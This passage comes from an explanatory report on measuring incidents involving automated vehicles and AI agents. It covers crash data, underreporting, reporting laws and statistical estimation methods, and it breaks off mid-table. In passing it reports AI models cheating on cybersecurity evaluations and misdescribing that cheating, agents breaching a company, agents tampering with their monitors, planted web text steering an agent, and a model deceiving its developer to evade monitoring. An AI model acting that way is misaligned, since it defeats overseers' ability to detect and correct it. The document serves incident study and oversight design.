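*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect in crash reports written by operators of vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS). Jang asked a language model to decide from the text which vehicle had struck the other, using only where they touched. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the operators' framing, even though Jang had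 instructed it to ignore fault.

A developer can check for this by comparing its clusters with the "found by" field. If 12 of the 14 reports in a cluster came from one monitor, the cluster may only reflect that monitor's template. The developer can then delete the standard phrases and run the clustering again. It can also change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the classification changes. Jang tested a model this way on a different judgement, whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Irrelevant edits, such as changing the operator's name, changed the model's answer in about 18% of cases.

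### Automated vehicles, with real exposure data

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. The order doesn't require them to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes detailed figures for miles without a driver. Santoro's claim that exposure data is readily available for automated vehicles is therefore true of only one large operator. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA rejects requests to add mileage, saying that the order exists to find defects, not to compare technologies.

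In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated crash rates for Waymo from 2021 to 2024. They first reduced 1,692 records to 977 distinct incidents, because two companies often reported the same crash. General Motors filed a duplicate of every report from its subsidiary Cruise, so counting the raw records would have doubled Cruise's crashes. Teoh and colleagues then read the descriptions and kept crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles.

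| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Among Waymo's cities, Phoenix has the most crashes but the lowest crash rate. Austin has the highest rate, based on two crashes. At Waymo's overall rate, its Austin mileage would produce 0.7 crashes on average, and two or more about 16% of the time. The gamma prior with shape 2 reduces the ratio of Austin's rate to Waymo's average from 2.8 to 1.5. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the rate for human drivers, but with one crash fewer it would have been about 48% below.

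The human crash rates also depend on reporting rules. Arizona's damage threshold for police reports was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Waymo's advantage may look larger in Phoenix partly because police there record smaller human crashes.

The comparison with human drivers also varies by type of crash. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. Only crashes with cyclists were more frequent, at 1.19 times the human rate, but there were just three of them and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. An analyst who singled out cyclist crashes because they had the highest relative rate among about a dozen crash types would be making the mistake that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure guards against.

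Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. They had no data on mileage by speed limit, so the difference may only mean that Waymo drives more on slow streets.

Jang included the other operators by comparing each crash type's share of all crashes, much like the disproportionality measures used for drugs. The study covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024. Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path had 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among driverless vehicles that they had among human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Waymo's rates per mile show a similar pattern for single-vehicle crashes, which fell by 85% while all crashes fell by 68%. However, both studies used the same federal reports, so this isn't independent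 confirmation. The finding on turns is less secure because a language model assigned the crash types and the federal data contain no field that could confirm that category.

Jang also used quasi-induced exposure, which treats how often a vehicle is hit as a rough measure of how much it drives. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while human drivers struck others as often as they were struck. If automated vehicles brake abruptly and so get hit more often, the method makes them look less likely to hit others than they are.

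Some patterns in these data came from how companies tow their vehicles and report incidents. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as severe, reversing crashes seemed to make up 10.3 times the share of severe crashes that they do among human drivers. But companies often tow a vehicle because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash qualified as severe. Defining a vehicle as driverless only if its operator was listed as "None" selected 455 Waymo incidents and one other, because Cruise recorded a remote operator instead. Comparing "driverless" with other vehicles would, in effect, have compared Waymo with its competitors.

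### The 2025 change in what counts

Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June of that year, still requires a report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an automated vehicle's crash leads to a tow. Companies must report any other automated vehicle crash only if it damages property. If the expected damage is $1,000 or less, they must report it only if their vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

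The new rule therefore removes many cases in which someone bumped into a stationary automated vehicle. That can change the pattern of manoeuvres in the reports even if nobody drives differently. In the 2021–2024 data, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 68 crashes and wasn't in 665. If the rule had removed half of the 665, the automated vehicle would have been the striking one in 17% of the remaining crashes, up from 9%.

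Removing minor crashes can also change the pattern by city. In Teoh and colleagues' data for all operators, San Francisco had about three times as many crashes as Phoenix (442 and 136). After they removed crashes too minor for a police report, it had less than twice as many (82 and 45). The count for Los Angeles fell from 54 to seven. NHTSA's new threshold differs from their test but also removes minor crashes, so it could change the comparison between cities in a similar way.

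NHTSA defends the change by saying that reports of slight damage are less likely to lead to action than the crash reports it still collects. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on companies. This may be reasonable for an agency looking for vehicle defects, but it leaves fewer reports of minor incidents for anyone trying to find weak points before a serious crash.

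An analyst who compares crashes before and after June 2025 should apply the new reporting criteria to the old reports, or count only crashes that were reportable under both sets of criteria, such as those with air bag deployments. An AI developer that raises its reporting threshold can make similar comparisons possible by continuing to apply the old threshold to a random sample of runs.

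## Why many incidents go unreported and what raises reporting

NHTSA's 2025 amendment excluded minor crashes from the records, but many other incidents are missing without anyone having decided to leave them out. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. With small changes, the same filters apply to a developer's own records.

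### Six filters

In the form-filling incident from the example record, an agent submitted a registration form that it should have left as a draft. A clerk at the supplier noticed three days later. If the supplier had processed registrations automatically, probably nobody would have noticed. The detection filter removes incidents with no visible effect, such as an agent reading a file it had no permission to open. It also removes incidents that happen out of the developer's sight. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open models can't easily observe what goes wrong when other people run those models.

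Next, the clerk has to realise that an AI system, not a careless employee, submitted the form. This step, called attribution, filters out incidents that look like human error or an ordinary software fault, as well as harms that only show up in statistics. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. The applicants can't see the pattern because each sees only their own refusal.

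Someone must then record the incident, and the record must survive. Incidents often go unreported when an engineer fixes them on the spot or the developer deletes the transcripts before anyone reads them. An AI incident can be hard to recreate afterwards because the system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a NIST workshop in May.

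Some incidents are never disclosed because they embarrass the people who know about them. Others are disclosed but not captured because the report reaches the wrong person. The clerk might complain to an account manager, who apologises and never tells the safety team. Public archives also have trouble capturing incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles that they happen to come across.

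Finally, the incident has to fit the record-keeper's definition. A database limited to actual harm would exclude the form, because the supplier deleted it in time.

Small differences at several filters multiply. Suppose agents submit 1,000 forms they should have left alone and read files without permission 1,000 times. The invented shares below show how many incidents of each kind reach the developer.

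| Filter | Unwanted submissions: share that passes | Remaining | Unauthorised reading: share that passes | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 600 | 10% | 100 |
| Attribution | 80% | 480 | 80% | 80 |
| Recording | 75% | 360 | 75% | 60 |
| Disclosure | 75% | 270 | 50% | 30 |
| Capture | 90% | 243 | 90% | 27 |
| Scope | 100% | 243 | 67% | 18 |

The records contain 13.5 times as many unwanted form submissions as incidents of the other kind, although the two kinds are equally common. A team that ranked them by how often they appear in the records would spend its review on form submissions.

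The table also shows that improving one filter can raise the count more than improving another. If staff disclosed every case of unauthorised reading they knew about, the count would rise from 18 to 36. If the developer detected 60% of the cases instead of 10%, it would rise to 108.

### How much other industries miss

Some of the best measurements of underreporting come from hospitals, where researchers can search patients' charts for harm that nobody reported. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on 795 patient records from three US hospitals. Trained reviewers searched each chart for triggers, such as an order for an antidote, and then checked whether treatment had harmed the patient. They found 354 adverse events. Software that screened the hospitals'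 billing codes found 35, and staff had voluntarily reported four, about 1% of the 393 events that the three methods found.

The health department's inspector general got a higher figure, about 14%, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Investigators identified cases of harm to older and disabled patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, and asked the hospitals which ones their reporting systems had captured. Administrators said that staff had not regarded 62% of the events as reportable, and that another 25% were of a type staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

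Those reasons are more useful to an AI developer than the 14% figure. In most unreported cases, staff didn't think the event counted. A promise of immunity doesn't help staff recognize what to report, but a clear list of examples might. However, administrators gave these explanations on their staff's behalf, and may have preferred to blame misunderstanding rather than fear.

Drug side effects go unreported on a similar scale. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In several studies of general practice, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, so doctors reported serious reactions about four times as often (20% against 5%). In several hospital studies, though, a median of 95% of serious reactions still went unreported.

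By contrast, an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and aircraft are reported. A bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft, and it usually isn't the crew's fault.

These percentages can't be applied to AI. At a reporting probability of 91%, the invented developer's 100 reports would represent about 110 incidents, and at 1% they would represent 10,000. Even a very low reporting probability doesn't change a ranking if it is the same in every cell, but the gap in reporting between serious and other drug reactions suggests that it often isn't.

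### What the public AI records favour

Mengesha and colleagues think an incident is most likely to enter a public database if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI. The chance is also higher if the victim is an individual consumer who has money, speaks English and complains loudly. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user fits this description. They expect bias cases that go through the courts to have a moderate chance, and incidents involving the credit-scoring model to have a low one, especially in a country where few people speak English.

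This ordering is a judgement based on how the databases collect their material, not a measurement of the incidents they missed, but it is consistent with research on aviation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a study by van der Meer and colleagues, which found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer. An analyst who relied only on newspapers would have had more material about the problem while it was shrinking.

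The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Meanwhile, companies seem to be disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they publish, fell from 58 to 40 over the same period. However, the index also changed some of its questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

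A developer with monitors doesn't have to rely on press reports alone, but its records also have gaps. As cited earlier, humans reported 38.3% of the detected incidents in generative AI cloud services. That is the share that monitors missed and people caught, and it can't be used to work out how many incidents both missed.

Company filings are another place to look for AI risks, because US law requires listed companies to tell investors about anything that could materially affect their business. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 recorded AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings by the company involved from both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had disclosed that incident's type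 of risk.

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company didn't disclose before or after the incident. Another 44.5% were of a type it disclosed both before and after. Only 5.2% were of a type it began disclosing afterwards, which suggests that incidents rarely change what companies disclose. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Companies' filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as damage to the supply of news. In November 2024, for example, the Gemini chatbot made by Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a student to die, and Alphabet had warned about that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Alphabet's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type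 of risk it hadn't mentioned in its filings.

The overall gap depends partly on how finely one sorts the risks. With seven broad categories, the share of incidents that no filing covered falls to 42%, and if a warning about any AI harm counts, it falls to 26%. However, an incident may count as covered because of a single general sentence written years earlier. The comparison also includes only incidents already in a public database, so it leaves out everything the press missed. Companies use securities filings to tell investors about risks to the company, and a reviewer looking for minor incidents will find very few there.

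### Why people stay silent

Fear of blame is the most familiar reason people don't report incidents. Kolomiiets cites interviews that Kioulepoglou and colleagues held with pilots in Greece, who mentioned blame, stigma and damage to their careers. Wei and Heim write that people still fear blame even in anonymous systems, and that a lack of confidentiality may change which types of incident people report as well as how many.

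An engineer at an AI developer might be willing to report that a model did something strange, but not that they had given it the wrong permissions. The records would then make the model look like the main source of trouble, and reviewers would spend too little time on how staff set up its access.

Workload also reduces reporting. The minimum record described earlier has 17 fields, and an engineer who had to fill in all of them by hand would soon stop reporting minor incidents. Staff also have the least time to report in the busiest weeks, so the number of reports can fall just when rushed changes may be most likely to cause incidents.

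Companies have legal reasons not to report incidents. Hoefer observes that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers need that information to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use it to show what the company knew. Publicity can deter companies just as much, particularly if competitors haven't disclosed similar problems of their own.

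Targets for low incident counts are probably the easiest of these problems to avoid. If a manager promises a bonus to any team with fewer than five incidents a month, the simplest way to earn it is to stop filing reports. Deaths and wiped databases are hard to hide, so teams would mainly leave out minor incidents. This might partly explain why, in the earlier US workplace figures, recordable incidents fell sharply while the death rate stayed level.

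Organisations that receive reports can also have reasons to avoid them. Wei and Heim note that a regulator may not ask for reports if it thinks they will make it look bad.

### Whether more reports are good news

If fear and overwork suppress reports, a team with many reports may just be more honest than the others. Amy Edmondson found evidence of this in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors. Instead, they recorded more, apparently because nurses there were willing to talk about them. A researcher who didn't know the error rates visited the units and described the more open ones as places where people weren't afraid to admit mistakes.

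Eight units is a small sample, but a much larger study found a similar pattern. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared reporting rates across hospitals in England. Staff at hospitals with higher rates tended to rate the reporting culture more favourably, but there was no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. Death rates are a crude measure of safety, since most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. Even so, the study supports linking higher reporting rates only to a better reporting culture, not to safer care.

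A high number of reports can also be a sign of danger. In the mining study, mines with a higher number of dangerous events had somewhat higher odds of a death the following year. The law required mines to report these events, so the counts probably depended less on willingness to report than they would in a voluntary system.

Kolomiiets cites a study of US commercial aviation by Gao and colleagues, who found that accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reports. This means that past accidents help to predict the number of reports, even after allowing for the number of past reports. The likely explanation is that an accident makes people notice and report things they would otherwise have let pass, though the test only establishes an order in time and some other factor could drive both. Safety offices treat voluntary reports as a leading indicator, but this finding suggests that the reports partly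 follow accidents. An AI developer should expect more reports after any widely publicised failure, including one at another company.

When reports rise, a team can get some idea of the cause by looking at incidents that are hard to overlook or hide. Suppose reports from coding in internal repositories go up from 37 to 60 in a quarter, with the same number of runs. If the number of incidents that broke a build or lost data stays at about eight, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If it also goes up, to 13, the work may have become more dangerous. Counts this small can't settle the matter, because chance alone could explain a change from eight to 13.

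For the same reason, managers shouldn't reward teams for filing many reports. A team could earn that reward by splitting one incident into five.

### What the law leaves out

Laws on AI incidents could make reporting less dependent on goodwill, but most minor incidents fall outside them. The EU AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, these are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. Near misses don't qualify, but an incident that did slight harm might qualify under the item on fundamental rights, which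 doesn't include the word "serious".

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and covers "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, without permission and with death or injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
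- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can be a near miss, and it doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Incidents must usually be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold.

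New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, originally defined incidents in terms of harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires developers to disclose incidents to the public.

Mengesha and colleagues also say that, as of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states required or encouraged AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim, however, count China. Its 2023 rules require generative AI providers to let users report problems, and the providers must tell the government about illegal content. These rules apply to what a system outputs and would not cover an agent that submits the wrong form.

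In October 2026, the White House task force designing a federal reporting process said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

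These definitions include far more minor incidents than the statutes do, and they don't require anyone to be harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa case looks like a control incident. The practices recommend that developers share both kinds with the government after meeting their legal duties. But the definitions count as instructed anything an attacker makes an agent do, so an agent tricked by text on a web page doesn't count as the source of a control incident.

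The invented incidents below show how much escapes each set of rules.

| Incident | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent submits a form meant to stay a draft; the supplier deletes it | No | No | Yes, if the action is "significant" |
| Text planted on a web page makes an agent try to send out a customer list; a filter blocks it | No | No | Not as a control incident, because an attacker directed it |
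| Model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work; no harm follows | No | Only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes, if the action is "significant" |
| Hospital software misspells a patient's name; a nurse corrects it | No | No | Probably not, because the mistake was part of the assigned task |

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. A rule that required reports to the authorities only for actual harm would have excluded all of these incidents. A developer that recorded only what such a rule required would have far fewer incidents to analyse.

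The federal definitions may still change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, and plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain.

### Whether to make near-miss reporting compulsory

In September 2026, GovAI proposed extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It argued mainly that the public had learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI developers and the companies that AI agents had broken into, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. If a developer can decide whether to mention a near miss, other developers may learn about the weakness behind it only when it causes harm.

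Evidence from other industries gives some support for mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires it. They also cite a study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Both examples mostly concern harm that has already happened, and a requirement to report near misses is harder to enforce. A breach has victims who may complain, but a regulator is unlikely to find out about a near miss that a company never mentions. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, which would give inspectors records to check.

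Companies also look for gaps in the wording of reporting rules. Some of the breach laws that Kesari studied exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A rule that requires companies to report "near misses" could leave more room for this, because the term is much vaguer than "encrypted".

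The reporting burden depends on the threshold for filing and the company's size. The hypothetical developer's 100 reports in 84 days come to about 435 a year. If each one took four hours to prepare for a regulator, the work would be roughly a full-time job for one person. A large laboratory could manage that easily, but a small company that deploys someone else's model might not. The regulator would have to read every company's reports. Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a system with reports of little use.

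A reporting mandate could also make staff less candid, which would damage the internal records that a safety team relies on. Wei and Heim cite evidence that people fear reporting even to their own organisation if the law requires it to pass on their names. The safety team could therefore receive fewer reports even if the regulator receives more.

Wei and Heim find that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because each needs a different design. They also describe a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. This suggests a narrow reporting mandate alongside a protected voluntary channel. The mandate could list easily recognised, potentially serious events, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, as the US mining rules do with roof falls. Developers could report these without naming individual staff. Reports of misspelt names and unwanted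 drafts could stay voluntary, because candour matters more than completeness for them.

### What raises reporting

Efforts to raise reporting usually start with confidentiality, where the recipient knows who filed a report but conceals it from everyone else. Anonymity, where even the recipient doesn't know, protects people better but prevents an investigator from going back to ask what happened. Confidentiality therefore suits near misses, which often need a follow-up question. Removing the name may not be enough at an AI developer, where a run number or the date of a change can identify the engineer. Reports shared between companies can likewise identify the company, since only a few could have produced a report about a very advanced model.

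Limited immunity reduces the fear of punishment. The US aviation regulator waives fines and licence suspensions for pilots who report a violation to NASA within 10 days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime or an accident. A developer could make a similar promise to engineers who promptly report giving an agent too much access. Immunity can also skew the records, because it matters most to people who expect to get caught. Pilots have more reason to report leaving their assigned altitude, which radar shows, than to report a lapse that nobody else saw.

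Such promises are easier to believe when an independent body receives the reports. NASA can't punish pilots, and Wei and Heim credit this with building trust in the aviation reporting system. But independence isn't enough by itself. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined it. Companies differ in size, so this isn't the share of railway workers covered. Some companies later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

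Those withdrawals suggest that people want to see results, such as the alerts aviation's system sends. A safety team can do this on a small scale by telling each reporter within a week or two what it found and what it changed. The railway example is only indirect evidence that feedback works, but giving feedback takes little effort and lets the team check whether it understood the report.

It is also easy to reduce the work of reporting. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, partly because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason not to report. Inside a developer, a button that attaches the transcript and fills in the version, tools and dates would leave staff with only a few sentences to write. Given the inspector general's findings, the form should also show examples of harmless incidents that qualify for reporting.

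Safe harbours extend immunity to companies as well as individuals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours before adopting them widely.

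The danger is that a company could report its own negligence to escape the consequences. A narrower rule would stop courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence, but they could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. That would protect people harmed by an incident, but companies might find it too weak to change their behaviour. Without any such rule, their lawyers will advise caution. National Law Review notes that the October practices don't mention legal privilege, and recommends having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate so that companies can keep the available protections. That may be sound legal advice, but it gives companies a reason to share less of what they learn.

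Automated monitors avoid most of these problems because they don't rely on people who may fear for their careers or tire of filling in forms. But they have gaps in coverage. A monitor that scans commands may catch every deleted file but miss an agent that treats silence as approval. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that ordinary security monitoring may fail to capture unauthorised actions by agents. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use are at an early stage.

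People still have to check what a monitor flags. If a monitor flagged 1% of the invented developer's 400,000 runs, staff would have 4,000 alerts to read in 84 days. At 15 minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about two people working full-time. A team that can't spare two people will raise the alert threshold, and minor incidents will be the first to go unflagged.

A monitored agent can also interfere with its monitor. The October practices recommend keeping agents away from monitoring software and logs, and treating agents' outputs as if they might contain attacks on the monitor. They also recommend having people verify key facts and running a second check with models from a different family, which should help if a monitor built on the agent's own model has the same blind spots as the agent.

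A new monitor can reduce reporting if staff assume it will catch everything. The developer should tell staff which kinds of incident the monitor can't detect, and ask them to report those in particular.

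## Estimating what is missing and testing the ranking

A developer can estimate how many incidents are missing from each cell and check whether they would change the ranking. The calculation starts from an identity:

reports = exposure × true rate × reporting probability

The developer knows the number of reports and the exposure. If it can estimate the reporting probability, it can divide the reported rate by that probability to estimate the true rate.

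Missing reports don't change the ranking if the reporting probability is the same in every cell. If it varies, two cells can change places, but only if their reporting probabilities differ by a larger factor than their reported rates do. Web research has 0.60 reports per 1,000 runs and coding in internal repositories has 0.22, a ratio of 2.7. Internal coding has the higher true rate if web research incidents are more than 2.7 times as likely to be reported.

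A difference that large is plausible. In the studies of general practice mentioned earlier, doctors were about four times as likely to report a serious drug reaction as drug reactions in general.

### Reading a random sample of runs

The most direct way to estimate a reporting probability is a random audit. The developer picks runs at random from its logs, reported or not, and staff read the transcripts. Suppose they read 5,000 of the 168,000 runs in internal repositories and find 11 incidents, or 2.2 per 1,000. At that rate, all 168,000 runs would contain about 370 incidents (11 × 168,000 / 5,000). The records contain 37, so the reporting probability is about 10%.

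A count of 11 has a 95% range of roughly 5.5 to 19.7, which implies 185 to 660 incidents in the cell and a reporting probability of 6% to 20%. The width of the range depends mainly on how many incidents the audit finds. An audit of 500 runs would find only about one, and the cell could then contain between 37 incidents, the number already known, and about 1,900.

Reading 5,000 transcripts at three minutes each would take 250 hours. Staff can use a monitor to get a more precise estimate in the same time. Suppose it flags 5% of the runs as suspicious, and these contain 300 of the 370 incidents. Staff could read 2,500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged runs, scale up the incident count from each group separately, and add the results. This estimate would have about a third less random error than one from 5,000 runs picked at random from the whole cell. Staff can't skip the unflagged runs, because they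 contain the incidents the monitor misses.

A sample from too narrow a group can be misleading. Kolomiiets checked pairs of aviation records that software had matched as describing the same accident. The first 40 pairs contained no errors, but all of those matches had depended on the operator's name. Kolomiiets then checked 30 matches of a type missing from the first 40, and four were wrong. An AI developer could make the same mistake if, as in the earlier example, it keeps transcripts for only 30 days and audits at the end of the 84-day period. The audit could sample only the last 30 days, when the incident rate may differ from that in the rest of the period.

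A random audit can find no problems even when some exist. Kolomiiets later checked 60 matches chosen at random from 3,441 and found no errors, but the error rate could still have been as high as 6.0%, or 205 wrong matches. As a rule of thumb, if n randomly chosen runs contain no incidents, the incident rate is probably below 3/n. If an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen sandbox runs found no incidents, a rate above 1 per 1,000 would therefore be unlikely.

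### Whether readers recognise every incident

The estimate of 370 assumes that readers recognise every incident in the transcripts they read. If they overlook three in ten, the transcripts in which they found 11 incidents actually contained about 16. The cell would then contain about 530 incidents, and the reporting probability would be 7%.

Even organisations that specialise in finding incidents can have trouble recognising them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found cheating by all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. When AISI asked the models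 about their behaviour, they described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. An auditor who reads only an agent's closing summary would therefore probably miss many incidents.

The developer can measure how much its readers miss by mixing transcripts with known incidents into the sample. If readers find 16 of 20 planted incidents, it can divide the audit's count by 0.8, which raises the estimate from 370 to about 460. The planted incidents should include some subtle ones that the team has staged, because somebody already noticed the incidents in earlier reports, so those are probably easier to spot than the ones still missing.

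Readers can also mistake permitted behaviour for an incident. Each such mistake adds about 34 to the estimated total, so a second person should check all 11. Some incidents leave no sign in the transcript, such as a wrong figure that looks plausible until a customer relies on it. An audit of transcripts can't estimate how many of these there are.

### Comparing two sources

Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, takes less work. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks. A developer can use two sources of reports in the same way. Suppose that in live-web research, monitors flagged 12 incidents and staff reported 10, with four on both lists. The developer then knows of 18 different incidents.

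| | Staff reported | Staff did not report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors flagged | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Monitors did not flag | 6 | 12 (estimated) | 18 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Monitors flagged four of the 10 incidents that staff reported, or 40%. If they also flag 40% of all incidents, their 12 flags imply a total of 12 / 0.4 = 30. Multiplying the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives the same answer:

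total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, tends to give too high an estimate when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction reduces the problem by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

total = (13 × 11) / 5 − 1 = 27.6

Both estimates are rough. Using a common approximation, the 95% range is about 21 to 51 incidents. A single matching error also makes a big difference. If the developer missed that an alert and a staff report were about the same run, the overlap would be three and the first formula would give 40. Recording the run number in every report prevents this.

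Capture-recapture requires the two sources to be independent, meaning that monitors must be as likely to flag an incident that staff reported as one that staff didn't. That often isn't true, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to be both reported and flagged. Suppose live-web research actually had 50 incidents, 10 of them conspicuous and 40 subtle.

| Incidents | Number | Flagged by monitors | Reported by staff | Expected in both |
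|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 6 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 3.6 |
| Subtle | 40 | 6 (15%) | 4 (10%) | 0.6 |
| All | 50 | 12 | 10 | 4.2 |

The developer would see nearly the same counts as before and estimate about 29 incidents, although there are actually 50. Most of the overlap comes from conspicuous incidents, which monitors catch 60% of the time. The formula applies a similar success rate to all incidents, but monitors miss 85% of the subtle ones.

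The way staff work can also make the sources dependent. If staff read the monitor's alerts and then file reports about the same runs, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low. If they don't report incidents they think the monitor has caught, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The report form should therefore record whether the reporter had already seen an alert.

Kolomiiets planned to use capture-recapture to estimate how many air accidents were missing from all the sources, but dropped the idea. The two global databases that would have served as separate lists were already part of the combined data set, so their overlap with it couldn't show how many accidents it had missed. For AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports. An incident that interests journalists is likely to be in both, so applying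 capture-recapture to them would probably underestimate the number of AI incidents.

A random audit doesn't have this problem, because conspicuous runs are no more likely than others to be in the sample. It still depends on readers recognising incidents when they see them. In internal coding, the developer can also check how many of the 11 incidents from the audit were already in its records. If the reporting probability is 10%, it should find about one. If it finds five, the sample probably wasn't random.

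### The corrected ranking

The developer has no estimates yet for the other two cells. Suppose it assumes a reporting probability of 80% for the sandbox and 50% for form filling.

| Cell | Reports | Reporting probability | Estimated incidents | Reported rate per 1,000 runs | Corrected rate per 1,000 runs |
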